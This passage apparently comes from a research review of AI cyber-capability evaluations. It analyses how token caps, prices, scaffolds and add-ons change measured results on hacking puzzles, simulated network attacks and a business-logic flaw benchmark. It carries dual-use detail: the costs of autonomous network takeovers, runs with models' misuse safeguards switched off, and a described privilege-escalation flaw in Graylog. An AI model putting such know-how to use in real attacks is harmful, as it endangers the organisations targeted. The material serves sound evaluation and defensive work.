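Subscription fees are hard to convert to a cost per attempt because the customer pays a flat fee for use up to some limit. A $200 monthly plan works out to $5 per attempt if it covers 40 attempts and $0.50 if it covers 400. An evaluator who uses a subscription should report the fee, the number of attempts, and what the tokens would cost at list rates.

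Open models, which anyone can download and run, have no single price. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that a 100-million-token run on its network ranges costs $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. These estimates use the developers' advertised prices, but AISI ran the open models through other providers and cautions that real costs may vary.

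In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) instead averaged three providers' prices for each open model. On capture-the-flag puzzles, the average attempt cost $0.57 with DeepSeek V4-Pro and $0.81 with Claude Opus 4.8. V4-Pro therefore cost 70% as much as Opus 4.8, whereas in AISI's range runs it cost about 1.4% as much as an Opus model. The results don't contradict each other, because the tasks, caps and Opus versions differ, but provider prices and caching may account for part of the gap.

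Organisations that run an open model themselves pay for machines instead of tokens. Crosley cites an Anthropic estimate of about $4,400 for 2,200 GPU-hours, or about $2 an hour per GPU. At that rate, a server with eight GPUs costs $16 an hour. If it processes 20 million tokens an hour, a million tokens cost $0.80, or $3.20 if the server is idle three-quarters of the time.

Low spending can also mean that a model did little work. In the puzzle tests of Kassianik and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol had the lowest cost per solved challenge, $0.42, but succeeded in only 9% of attempts. All 106 of its failures were refusals, which cost almost nothing.

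### The $80 run and the $12,500 run

Two published prices for the same range show how much these conventions can differ. In April 2026, AISI reported how Claude Mythos Preview performed on The Last Ones with up to 100 million tokens per attempt, but gave no price. In *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*, Breunig (2026) put each attempt at $12,500 without showing the calculation. In *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?*, Bowley cited AISI's methodology paper for a price of about $80 for the best run of the older Claude Opus 4.6, also at 100 million tokens. Bowley added that Mythos Preview cost five times as much per token, which would suggest about $400.

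Prices at the time explain the difference. Crosley lists Mythos Preview at $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, and Opus 4.6 at $5 and $25, so the fivefold ratio is correct. Breunig's $12,500 matches the price of 100 million tokens if every token is billed as output. Crosley's post originally had $12,500 in its title, but Crosley now calls that figure a ceiling.

Applied to Opus 4.6, that method gives $2,500, about 30 times what the run cost. AISI's later figure of roughly $85 supports the $80 that Bowley reported. At Opus 4.6's prices, 100 million tokens would cost $500 as uncached input and $50 as cache reads, so a total of $85 is possible only if at least 92% of the tokens were cache reads. The costs in another set of AISI's cyber tests are consistent with this. With a limit of 50 million tokens, even the most expensive run cost less than $60, so a run that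 used the whole limit cost less than $1.20 per million tokens.

With the same mix of tokens, a Mythos Preview run would have cost about $425. Each million tokens of output in place of cache reads would have added roughly $120. The run would have cost $12,500 only if all 100 million tokens had been output.

Bowley's own estimate for Mythos Preview was $880 per run, on the grounds that the later steps of the attack need more tokens. However, AISI stopped both models at 100 million tokens, and the $80 run had already used that many, so only a more expensive mix of tokens could account for the increase.

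The correction weakens Bowley's conclusion that a human expert would be cheaper. Bowley estimated that an expert's 14 hours would cost $1,750 to $2,625, and that each success by Mythos Preview cost $2,900 to $3,500. The model completed the range in three of ten attempts, so at $425 per run, each success costs about $1,400. Ten attempts are too few to show which is cheaper, because the model's cost per success could plausibly be anywhere from about $700 to $3,900. AISI estimates that an expert would need 20 hours, which would cost between $2,500 and $3,800 at Bowley's rates.

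### Hours, machines and people

Elapsed time can rise even when cost falls. When Lu and Chen gave OpenAI's Codex agent a searchable map of the code, the bill for ten tasks fell from $21.43 to $15.62, but total running time rose from 3.6 to 7.7 hours. The agent also solved one fewer task.

Elapsed time also depends on how busy the supplier is and how many attempts run at once. A time limit favours models that suppliers serve quickly, because a model producing 150 tokens a second can write three times as much as one producing 50. Customers can also buy speed with options such as Anthropic's fast mode, which offers up to 2.5 times the output speed for twice the price.

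Hours matter most when defenders are racing attackers. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the model's quickest run on AISI's hardest range took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50. For a company with an unpatched system, the time may matter more than the cost.

The agent also needs a machine to build and run its target on. Kassianik and colleagues leave out the cost of servers, storage and analysts' time, and treat the command line as free. They do count paid database lookups, which cost up to $1.29 each, even when the answer was already saved and nothing was bought. Otherwise a second run would look cheaper than the first only because someone had already bought the data.

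Leaving out the cost of the machine makes little difference for a small puzzle. Anthropic charges $0.05 an hour for a container to run code, after a free allowance, so ten hours cost 50 cents. But for a large target, the machine could cost more than the model. If building and fuzzing a browser takes ten hours on a $3-an-hour machine, that adds $30.

Human time can cost more than running the model. Crosley describes an Anthropic session in which GLM-5.3-Flash, an open model, turned the public details of a fix in the Chrome browser into a working attack. It took eight hours of model time, $20.40 at list prices and 20 minutes of a researcher's attention. At Bowley's rates of $125 to $190 an hour, those 20 minutes cost $42 to $63, or two to three times as much as the model.

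When AISI used AI to look for flaws in its own research platform, Crosley notes, the tokens cost under £1,000, but checking the reports to separate the important ones from the noise required its most experienced engineers. Evaluators should record checking time separately from set-up time, because set-up happens once and every report, true or false, adds to the checking.

### When equal tokens and equal money disagree

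The ranking under each kind of matching can also change with the budget. In another invented example, the average price per million tokens, across all token types, is $2 for model A and $10 for model B.

| Tokens per task | Model A solves | Model B solves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 30% | 20% |
| 10 million | 36% | 45% |
| 100 million | 42% | 70% |

At 10 million tokens per task, B solves 45% of tasks and A solves 36%, but B's tokens cost $100 and A's cost $20. With $20 per task, A can still use 10 million tokens and solve 36%, while B can use only 2 million. B gains 25 percentage points for every tenfold increase in tokens, so at 2 million it solves about 45 − 25 × log₁₀(5), or 27.5%, which is 8.5 points below A.

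At $200 per task, A has 100 million tokens and solves 42%, while B has 20 million and solves about 52.5%. The curves cross at about 3.4 million tokens when compared at equal token budgets, and at about $56 per task when compared at equal dollar budgets. "B is better" and "A is better value" could therefore both be true at one budget but not at another.

Now suppose B's supplier cuts its price to $4 per million tokens. B now gets 5 million tokens for $20 and solves about 37.5%, slightly more than A. Neither model has changed, so the token-matched ranking stays the same, but the cost-matched ranking at $20 has reversed.

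### Which unit suits which question

Tokens are a better unit than dollars for comparing capability, even though equal tokens do not mean equal computation. Dollar figures partly account for differences in computation, because larger models tend to cost more per token, but prices also reflect profit margins, discounts and introductory offers. Researchers who want to compare computation directly need figures that usually only the supplier has.

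The useful measure of an attacker's expense is the dollar cost per success using the cheapest method available to them, which may be an open model on rented machines instead of the highest-scoring system. That cost also has to include any skilled help the attacker needs, since $20 of tokens is little use to someone who can't supply the 20 minutes of expert attention required to use them.

A defender has to budget both dollars and hours. Suppose a team has $10,000 and 100 hours of engineers' time, and each bug report costs $20 in tokens to produce and takes an hour to check. The hours run out after 100 reports, when the team has spent only $2,000 on tokens. The team would find more bugs if the share of false reports were halved, but not if the price of tokens were.

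The best way to measure progress over time is to compare results at fixed token budgets, adjusting for changes in tokenizer. The time a human would need also indicates how hard a task is. For each of 211 software tasks and 78 capture-the-flag tasks, AISI plotted the fewest tokens any agent needed to solve it against the time a human would take. Tasks that take people longer generally needed more tokens, though with a lot of variation.

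A small fixed token budget can exclude long tasks and make progress look slower than it is. Crosley reports that AISI's estimate of growth in the length of tasks models can complete was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens per task than at 2.5 million. Tracking dollar costs over the same period instead measures how quickly a given ability is becoming affordable.

Evaluators can serve all these readers by publishing each model's token counts, split into uncached input, cache writes, cache reads and output, along with a dated price list. Irregular also suggests reporting token counts alongside dollars, because a challenge that costs $500 to solve today might cost $50 in a year. From the counts in the first table, readers can calculate that the same run would cost $4.97 at Opus 4.6's prices, or reprice it when a new list appears. They could not do this from only a total of 100 million tokens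 and a price of $85, because the discount on cache reads differs between models.

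## Experiments that vary the budget

Several groups have given AI agents much larger budgets than usual to see how many more successes they achieve. Most of this evidence comes from AISI's tests on hacking puzzles and simulated networks, where success mostly kept rising as the budget grew. A university team tested agents on real applications, looking for flaws that cause no crash, and found that a larger budget helped very little.

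### Larger caps on hacking puzzles

In March 2026, AISI and Irregular each ran part of their private collection of cyber tasks with unusually large caps. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Both compared models released before November 2025 with models released during that month. AISI used compaction so the agent could keep working through long runs, and Irregular took a similar approach.

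Larger budgets helped both groups of models, and the newer ones gained more. The agents solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the token cap rose from 10 million to 50 million. In a suite of 71 tasks, that would be about six that an evaluator stopping at 10 million tokens would record as unsolved. AISI and Irregular concluded that recent models could productively use 10 to 50 times the usual token budget.

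The average run at AISI cost about $10. Irregular's average costs ranged from under $1 on easier challenges to as much as $20 on medium and most hard ones, and a few of the hardest approached $100. A single long run is affordable, but measuring a success rate takes many runs. At $10 each, five attempts at each of 71 tasks cost $3,550 for one model.

On difficult challenges, both groups' cost per success fell and then rose as the cap increased. AISI suggests using the cap with the lowest cost per success as a guide, although the success rate can keep rising at higher caps.

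The experiment could not separate the model's contribution from the scaffold's. AISI thinks that the ability to use a large budget depends on the model, because older and newer models gained different amounts in the same type of scaffold. The tasks are private, so outsiders cannot check the result by rerunning them.

In June 2026, McFadyen and colleagues, most of whom work at AISI, published a closer analysis covering 71 capture-the-flag puzzles and ten models, from OpenAI's o3 (April 2025) to Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026). Each model made five attempts at each puzzle, with a cap of 50 million tokens. All ten were still improving at the cap, though two late successes in a model's 355 attempts were enough to count as improving.

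The June analysis reused cyber data that AISI had already collected, so it does not independently confirm the March result. Kassianik and colleagues provide better confirmation. They ran 39 Cybench puzzles three times each with different models and much smaller caps. DeepSeek V4 Flash, a cheap open model, succeeded in 76.1% of attempts with a cap of $0.80 and 86.4% with a cap of $2.10. The higher cap added about $18 to the total cost and produced 12 more successes, at about $1.50 each, compared with about $0.34 each for the first 89. GPT-5.5 had less to gain because it already achieved most of its successes below the lower cap.

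The same team tested a defensive task, in which the agent answers 31 questions about a recorded attack by searching a company's logs. Doubling V4 Flash's spending cap from $2.10 to $4.20 raised its score only from 73.0% to 73.9%. The agent made only 11% more tool calls, so most runs probably ended on their own before reaching the lower cap. Kassianik and colleagues found that searching carefully mattered more than searching more in this task.

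### Reach, reliability and efficiency

A newer model can score higher at a given budget because it solves new tasks, solves the same tasks more often, or solves them with fewer tokens. McFadyen and colleagues measured these gains separately:

- Reach is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two separate attempts. Requiring two excludes a single lucky success.
- Reliability is the share of attempts that succeed on the tasks within reach.
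- Efficiency is the number of output tokens that the model needs to solve those tasks.

Suppose an older model solves puzzle A in two of five attempts, using 80,000 output tokens each time, and never solves puzzle B. A newer model solves A in all five attempts, using 30,000 tokens each time, and solves B in three of five. The newer model has greater reach because it can solve B. Its reliability on A is also higher, at 100% instead of 40%, and it solves A with fewer than half the tokens.

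McFadyen and colleagues compared model generations on the hacking puzzles and five other benchmarks. Newer models had greater reach on all six, greater reliability on five and better efficiency on four. The researchers concluded that progress came mainly from reach and reliability. The hacking puzzles fit this conclusion less well than the other benchmarks because they showed the largest efficiency gain, as well as large gains in reach and reliability. All three gains were greater on harder puzzles.

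Newer models also solve harder tasks, which use more tokens and can hide a real gain in efficiency. McFadyen and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using only tasks that every model could solve, and found a similar effect of model generation on the hacking puzzles.

If a new model's main advantage is that it can solve long, difficult puzzles, a small token cap hides much of that advantage. If its main advantage is efficiency, a small cap exaggerates it. For example, one model might need 1.5 million tokens for a puzzle and another 3 million. With a cap of 2 million, only the first succeeds, but with a cap of 5 million, both do.

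### Benchmarks that levelled off

McFadyen and colleagues tested six models on five benchmarks outside cybersecurity. The table compares scores at the largest cap typical of published evaluations with scores at the largest cap in the experiment.

| Benchmark | Usual cap, in tokens | Largest cap tested | Average gain, in points | Models still improving at the largest cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | None |
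| SWE-Bench Pro (changes to real software) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | Some |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | All six |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | Mostly newer ones |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | One or two |

HealthBench is the clearest case where a larger budget barely helps. SWE-Bench Pro also appears to gain little, but mainly because its usual cap is already so large. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%. Whether a benchmark appears to respond to budget therefore depends on the range of budgets the evaluator tests. The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because it comes from only 12 problems.

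Some of these flat curves are also weak evidence about large budgets, because the agents never used them. In the runs without success feedback, 92% of attempts on SWE-Bench Pro, 94% on FrontierMath and 100% on HealthBench ended because the agent kept submitting the same answer. More tokens would have changed nothing unless the scaffold had also pushed those agents towards a different approach.

Every agent in the cyber runs received feedback on success but not on partial progress, so McFadyen and colleagues could not compare results with and without success feedback on cyber tasks. On Humanity's Last Exam, they found that repeated submissions added 25.2 points with this feedback and 9.3 without it. On SWE-Bench Pro, the gains were 16.0 and 12.7 points. Feedback did not significantly affect success on the other three benchmarks.

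Feedback probably matters less on a hacking puzzle than on an exam question. The puzzle's flag usually has a recognisable form, such as the competition's name followed by a string in braces, so finding it usually confirms success. An agent searching real software for an unspecified bug often has no such confirmation, especially when the flaw causes no crash. It may stop too early with a false report or abandon a real flaw and spend the rest of its budget elsewhere.

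### Attacks on simulated networks

Network ranges test whether extra budget helps with a long chain of steps. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (Folkerts, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on two ranges. One was The Last Ones, the 32-step attack on a company network, and the other was a seven-step attack on an industrial control system.

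Performance rose with the logarithm of the token budget and showed no plateau. Going from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved it by up to 59% in relative terms. Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 9.8 steps of The Last Ones with 10 million tokens, so a 59% gain would bring it to about 15.6. An attacker with no particular skill could get this improvement by paying for a higher token cap.

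Newer models made a bigger difference than larger budgets. With a fixed budget of 10 million tokens, the average number of steps rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o, released in August 2024, to 9.8 for Opus 4.6, released 18 months later. On the industrial range, even the most recent models averaged only 1.2 to 1.4 of the seven steps.

Counting steps can exaggerate progress. The best single run completed 22 of the 32 steps (69%), but the researchers estimated at the time that those steps made up only about 6 of the 14 hours (43%) a human expert would need for all 32. The remaining steps were slower, so an agent that completes the early steps quickly can still be far from a full takeover.

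Later results also qualify the finding of no plateau. When McFadyen and colleagues plotted five models on The Last Ones with up to 100 million tokens, three were still improving, but the oldest and the newest had levelled off. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest, seemed to have reached the limit of its ability, while Mythos Preview, the newest, had a high average and few steps left to gain. The budget still mattered for finishing the range, since AISI reports that no model completed it with a cap below 30 million tokens.

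By December 2026, two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, could solve Zero Energy, a much harder range that AISI had spent five months designing, building and securing. It has stronger defences than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted route in. According to AISI, both models succeeded in every run they finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra completed 12 runs, with a median cost of $168 and a median time of 15.4 hours. GPT-6 Astra completed 11, with medians of $429 and 42.6 hours.

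The two Astra models look equal on success rate alone, but the newer one typically cost about 40% as much as the older one. Both models would also look much weaker under a smaller budget. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run cost $168, so a cap just below that would have stopped about half of its runs before they succeeded, lowering the reported success rate from 100% to about 50%.

The cost per success depends on the mean, so it could be higher than the median if a few runs were very expensive. Twelve successes in 12 runs are consistent with a true success rate as low as 76%. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse. Thesis9 notes that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start and that no security team was watching the network. The $168 is therefore the price of solving this range under favourable conditions, and breaking into a defended company could cost more.

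### How the budget changes a measured trend

AISI also summarises a model's cyber ability as a time horizon, based on how long tasks take a skilled person. The 80% time horizon is the task length at which the model has an 80% chance of success. To estimate it, AISI fits a curve to the model's success rates on tasks of different lengths and finds where the curve crosses 80%.

A token cap shortens the measured horizon because longer tasks need more tokens. As a rough guide, AISI says that an agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, and millions for one that takes an hour. A cap of 2.5 million tokens is therefore more than enough for short tasks but stops many attempts at long ones. Those attempts count as failures in the fitted curve, even if the agent was making progress.

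When AISI raised the token cap from 2.5 million to 50 million, the estimated horizon at the current frontier rose from about 2 hours to about 14 hours. For one recent model, it rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours.

The larger cap also made progress look faster, because newer models gained more from it than older ones. For models released over the past year, the trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. AISI had previously estimated, using the smaller cap, that horizons were doubling every 4.7 months. If that trend were 60% steeper, horizons would double about every 2.9 months and grow about 17-fold in a year instead of about 6-fold. This is only an illustration, because AISI calculated the 4.7-month doubling time over a longer period than the 60% difference.

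Using the same cap for every model therefore does not produce a single correct rate of progress. Two evaluators could test the same models on the same tasks, each using one cap throughout, and still report very different doubling times because they chose different caps.

The 14-hour estimate is less certain than the direction of the change. AISI says the longest task in its suite takes a person 12 hours, so the estimate extends the fitted curve beyond any task the models attempted. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded almost every time on the longest tasks, even with the 2.5-million-token cap. Because they rarely failed, the data cannot show at what task length their success rates would fall to 80%, and their upper error bars are large. AISI also cautions that human time is an imperfect measure of difficulty.

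### Business-logic flaws and a larger budget

A business-logic flaw breaks a rule that belongs to a particular application, such as who may approve a payment. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery or Memorization?*, describe one in Graylog, a log-management program. Graylog allowed ordinary users to create access tokens, which work like passwords, for their own accounts. The server checked the requesting user's permissions but not whether the new token was for that same user. An ordinary user could therefore create a token for an administrator's account and act as the administrator. The server's response looked the same as it did for a legitimate request.

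The researchers built a benchmark, AnonVul, from 132 flaws of this kind in real software. The agent can use only the running application in one setting, and can also read the source code in the other. The researchers changed product names and other identifying details so that a model could not simply recall a published report. Hidden monitors in each application detect whether the agent has broken the specific rule.

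In the main test, six systems made one attempt at each flaw in each setting, with limits of 20 minutes and $5. The best, Claude Opus 4.8 running in the Claude Code scaffold, succeeded in 23% of its attempts. All six systems failed on 69 of the 132 flaws in both settings.

Yang and colleagues then raised the limits to 60 minutes and $50 for ten of those 69 flaws. They reran the six original systems and added two stronger models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. With eight systems, ten flaws and two settings, they scheduled 160 attempts.

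| System | Scheduled | Blocked by provider safeguards | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20 | 1 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20 | 0 | 3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 20 | 0 | 1 |
| Four other original systems | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Total | 160 | 21 | 8 |

The eight successes involved only three of the ten flaws. Five came within the old limits of 20 minutes and $5, so the larger budget cannot explain them. The other three exceeded those limits, two on a flaw in XWiki and one on a flaw in Wagtail. Four of the eight successes came from GPT-5.6 Sol, which had not taken part in the main test. The rest came from systems that had failed on the same flaws before and were given another attempt.

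A measure of the budget's effect should compare the same attempts under both sets of limits. Of the 139 attempts that ran, five (3.6%) succeeded within the old limits and eight (5.8%) within the new ones. This is a gain of only about two percentage points, or 60% in relative terms. The relative gain is almost the same as the largest in the network-range study, but with only three extra successes, it could easily be much larger or smaller.

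The choice of flaws also limits the result. Yang and colleagues tested a larger budget only on some of the hardest cases, so they did not measure how the success rate on all 132 flaws changes with budget. They left out, for example, the 20 flaws that exactly one of the six systems had solved. The other five systems might have been close to solving some of those, and extra time might have helped more there than on the flaws tested.

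In practice, the experiment tripled the budget at most, by raising the time limit from 20 to 60 minutes. It also raised the spending limit from $5 to $50, but that mattered less because only eight of the 1,353 failures in the main test had stopped at the $5 limit. AISI's time-horizon comparison used a twentyfold increase in tokens. On a curve that gains 5 points per doubling, a twentyfold increase adds about 22 points and a threefold increase about 8.

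Excluding blocked attempts raises the overall success rate only slightly, from 5.0% of all scheduled attempts to 5.8% of those that ran, but it can have a much larger effect on a single model's result. Yang and colleagues report blocked attempts separately and leave GPT-6 Astra unranked. Kassianik and colleagues count refusals as failures, so Claude Fable 5, which refused all 117 of its puzzle attempts, scores 0%. That score accurately describes what an ordinary customer would get, but it doesn't measure whether the model could solve the puzzles.

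The AnonVul budget experiment has no evidence about GPT-6 Astra's ability because all of its attempts were lost, although Astra solved Zero Energy in every completed run with its safeguards off. If newer models benefit most from large budgets, as AISI found, the experiment may have lost the system most likely to show a gain.

Records of individual runs show how extra time can be wasted. On Grav, a website management system, GPT-5.6 Sol spent the full hour and $27.62 testing wrong guesses about password resets, login sessions and two-factor authentication. On the automation tool n8n, the same model tried 10,000 ID numbers and several other broad attacks, and ran out of time without submitting anything. On XWiki, Kimi K2.6 kept guessing at past vulnerabilities and invented reference numbers for them.

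Knowing the name of the software helped far more often. Yang and colleagues chose 20 flaws to balance earlier successes and failures, then restored product names and versions in one set of attempts and hid them in a matching set. The success rate was 41% with the names and 21% without. Some of this gain may come from recalling published flaws rather than discovering new ones. The budget experiment also used harder flaws, so the two gains are not directly comparable.

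### Why the results differ

One likely reason is that hacking puzzles and network attacks give the agent more signs of progress. The agent can build on a stolen password that works on another machine, or a decrypted file that turns into readable text. With a memory bug, a crash can show that the input has reached the faulty code. With a business-logic flaw, the agent may receive a normal response to every request and never learn that one of them was close. In the main AnonVul test, the most common failure, at 35%, was not working out which rule the application should have enforced.

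AISI suggests that extra compute helps most when agents can check their work and recover from mistakes, and that it may help less when feedback is absent, delayed or noisy. The AnonVul results fit that explanation but do not test it. A direct test would compare agents on the same flaws and budgets, with and without intermediate feedback.

Success feedback alone probably does not explain the difference. AnonVul can also be set to tell an agent that it has broken the target rule, which can keep the agent from discarding a correct answer. But this confirmation comes only after the agent has found the flaw, so it does not help an agent that is investigating the wrong part of the application.

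The scaffolds differed too. McFadyen and colleagues used one simple scaffold for all the models in their main experiment, with compaction for long runs. Yang and colleagues ran Claude models in Claude Code, OpenAI models in Codex and the three open models in mini-swe-agent. None of the open models succeeded in the larger-budget experiment, but they ran only in mini-swe-agent, so the results don't separate the effect of the models from that of the scaffold.

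AISI made several attempts at each puzzle, while Yang and colleagues made one attempt per flaw in each setting. A system with a 10% chance of success on every attempt would have a 12% chance of scoring zero in 20 attempts. Yang and colleagues also reran ten successful attempts and ten failed ones, and five of the successes became failures. They deliberately included the five known reversals, so the reruns can't be used to estimate how often results reverse, but they do show that one attempt can be misleading.

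Extra time might also be better used for fresh attempts. When McFadyen and colleagues split the token budget for TerminalBench into ten attempts, the success rate rose from 66% to 72%. Newer models benefited less, however, and Claude Opus 4.6 did worse.

Fresh attempts may have a similar advantage on AnonVul. Five of 139 attempts succeeded within the old limits, and giving the other 134 up to 40 more minutes produced three more successes. At the initial success rate, two fresh 20-minute attempts would produce a success about 7% of the time, compared with about 2% for continuing the same run. But that rate might not hold for repeated attempts at such hard flaws, and some of the first five successes may have come from GPT-5.6 Sol trying the flaws for the first time.

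## Experiments that change the scaffold or the reasoning effort

The AnonVul tests could not separate the model's effect from the scaffold's. Other researchers have tried to by keeping the model fixed and changing the scaffold, and a few have changed the reasoning effort. Either change can move a result as much as switching models does, although most of the experiments are too small to give a precise figure.

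### How a scaffold comes to favour one model

*MedicalHarness* (2026), which compares scaffolds on medical tasks, divides a scaffold's work into building the model's input text, carrying out the model's actions and deciding when to stop. A design choice in any of these areas can help one model but hinder another.

One such choice is the format of tool calls. *Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) ran five models in four scaffolds on computer tasks outside security. In the OpenHands scaffold, Kimi K3 often asked to edit a file but left out the new content. OpenHands stops a run after several identical failures, and it stopped 55 runs this way, 48 of them because of Kimi's incomplete edits. Only one of the stopped runs scored above zero. Kimi avoided the error in openJiuwen, a scaffold with separate tools for writing and editing. An agent hunting for vulnerabilities that was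 stopped this way would miss the vulnerability even if it had already worked out which file triggers it.

Prompt wording also affects how many flaws a model finds. *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (Galea Curmi and Wilde, 2026) tested four models on about 150 source files of a production program and counted the confirmed security flaws. With a prompt of a few sentences, GPT-5.5 found 80 on average and the cheaper Composer-2.5 found 72.5. With a much longer prompt that listed some 27 types of flaw and explained how to avoid false alarms, GPT-5.5 found 86.5 and Composer-2.5 found 91.5. Each figure is the average of only two runs, and a model's count could shift by a third between runs, so the change in ranking may be due to chance.

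GLM-5.1's rise from 30.5 flaws to 71.5 is harder to dismiss, but its cost per run also rose, from $13 to $71. When the researchers added a map of function calls to the long prompt, GLM found 42 flaws at $24 per run. Some prompts lead the model to do more work, so part of the apparent effect of wording may come from higher spending.

The way a scaffold handles long histories can also favour one model. Showing only the last three exchanges, as the Cybench scaffold did, does little harm to a model that keeps careful notes but handicaps one that relies on rereading earlier output. A model that writes long answers fills the available space sooner, so it loses more under the same rule.

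Caching affects the cost of a run and therefore any result measured in dollars. In tests by Li and colleagues, openJiuwen drew 94–99% of its input from the cache, while the other scaffolds drew 49–77%. At Claude Opus 5.5 prices, ignoring the surcharge for storing text in the cache, a million input tokens cost about $0.31 if 97% come from the cache and $1.72 if 60% do. Under the same dollar cap, a model with the 60% rate could read less than a fifth as much as one with the 97% rate.

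A model does better in a scaffold whose time limits and stopping rules suit its habits. PI, a minimal scaffold, sets no time limit on commands. GPT-6 Astra set its own limit on more than half of its commands in PI and did well there. Kimi K3 did not set one in an image-editing task, where a command hung waiting for input until the run hit its 40-minute deadline without a result. In openJiuwen the same mistake produced a timeout message after 300 seconds, and Kimi diagnosed the fault and passed. A bug-hunting agent could easily lose a run the same way, since a fuzzer keeps running until something stops it.

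Tuning the scaffold adds to all these effects. Developers tune it by watching a model fail and fixing the cause, which removes the faults that affect that particular model. If they tune on the tasks they later report, the score also reflects fixes that may not help with any other program.

### One model in three scaffolds

In the clearest example from vulnerability finding, Lu and Chen gave four agents ten tasks from CyberGym, a benchmark of past open-source vulnerabilities. Each agent received the source code and the point where input enters, but no description of the flaw. An attempt succeeded if any input the agent submitted crashed the vulnerable program.

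| Scaffold | Model | Solved, of 10 | Total cost | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 10 | $8.58 | $0.86 |
| EnIGMA | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 5 | $21.06 | $4.21 |
| Cybench | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 5 | $49.34 | $9.87 |
| Codex | GPT-5.5 | 8 | $21.43 | $2.68 |

DeepSeek running in OpenCode beat GPT-5.5 at a third of the cost per success, but DeepSeek running in Cybench solved fewer tasks than GPT-5.5 at nearly four times the cost. An evaluator who tested DeepSeek in only one of these scaffolds would see only one of these results. GPT-5.5 never ran in the other three scaffolds, so the experiment cannot show which model is better.

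Lu and Chen made one attempt per task. OpenCode solved every task, so its results differ from EnIGMA's only on the five that EnIGMA failed. If neither scaffold were better, each of those five tasks would be equally likely to favour either one, and the probability that all five would favour the same scaffold would be 2 × 0.5⁵, or about 0.06. The comparison with Cybench gives the same probability. These runs alone therefore don't rule out chance as an explanation.

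Other runs in the study make chance a much less likely explanation for OpenCode's advantage. Lu and Chen repeated the ten tasks with each of four cost-saving add-ons, which brings the total to 50 runs per scaffold, counting the original runs. OpenCode succeeded in all 50, Cybench in 21 and EnIGMA in 19. Cybench and EnIGMA each failed at least once on eight or more of the ten tasks. If OpenCode were no better than the scaffold it was compared with, there would be less than a 1% chance that every task on which the two differed would favour OpenCode. The advantage might still be smaller on other programs, because ten tasks are a narrow sample.

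The scaffolds differ in several ways, so it is uncertain which difference explains the results. OpenCode rejects malformed tool calls before running them, while the Cybench scaffold extracts a command from the model's text. Cybench and EnIGMA also cut old history without summarising it, which Lu and Chen suspect forced the model to repeat work. The records of 17 Cybench runs and 17 EnIGMA runs contain no test of a candidate input, while those of every OpenCode run contain at least one.

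Across all 200 runs, agents used 43.1% of tokens while finding and understanding code and 17.3% while reasoning about the flaw and how to trigger it, for a total of 60.4%. These figures include the history that the scaffold resent with each request, so they do not measure new reading. The total is more reliable than the split, because a review of the labels moved about 12 percentage points from understanding code to reasoning about the flaw but barely changed the total.

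One researcher judged what had blocked each of the 67 failed runs, attributing 40% of the blockage to difficulty reasoning about the flaw and 28% to difficulty understanding the code. Making code reading cheaper would therefore lower the cost but would not address the most common cause of failure.

### Add-ons that promise to cut the bill

The four add-ons are meant to save money. AgentDiet uses a cheaper model to compress the agent's history. Revelio ranks guesses about the flaw before the agent starts, PAgent gives the agent a record of which code its inputs reached, and CodeGraph provides a searchable map of the code.

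The add-ons' effects depended on the scaffold. Adding PAgent to the Cybench scaffold cut the cost from $49.34 to $15.25 and gained one success, but adding it to EnIGMA raised the cost by 10% and lost two successes. OpenCode already solved every task at low cost, and all four add-ons raised its cost, by 18% to 31%. The agent succeeded both with and without the add-on, and spent less with it, in only 39 of 160 comparisons (24%).

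The cost of helper models reduced some of the savings. With AgentDiet on Cybench, spending on the main model fell by 62%, but total spending, including the helper, fell by only 43%. In seven comparisons, spending on the main model fell but the cost of the helper made total spending rise.

Lu and Chen later ran the same add-ons on 20 other CyberGym tasks. Codex used GPT-5.5 both times, yet every effect on its bill changed direction:

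| Add-on | Change in Codex's bill, first 10 tasks | Change in Codex's bill, 20 other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDiet | −26% | +33% |
| Revelio | +15% | −2% |
| PAgent | −21% | +41% |
| CodeGraph | −27% | +26% |

On the first ten tasks, adding PAgent to Codex raised the number solved from eight to ten and lowered the cost, which made it look like the best add-on for Codex. On the other 20 tasks, Codex with PAgent solved no more tasks than Codex alone and cost 41% more.

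Lu and Chen's own tool, AVRI, stores what the agent has learned about how input reaches risky code. On the 20 tasks, it cut Codex's cost by 18% and OpenCode's by 24% without reducing the number of successes. These savings also come from one run per task and are smaller than most of the differences in the table, so they need to be replicated before a buyer relies on them.

### Several scaffolds working on the same puzzles

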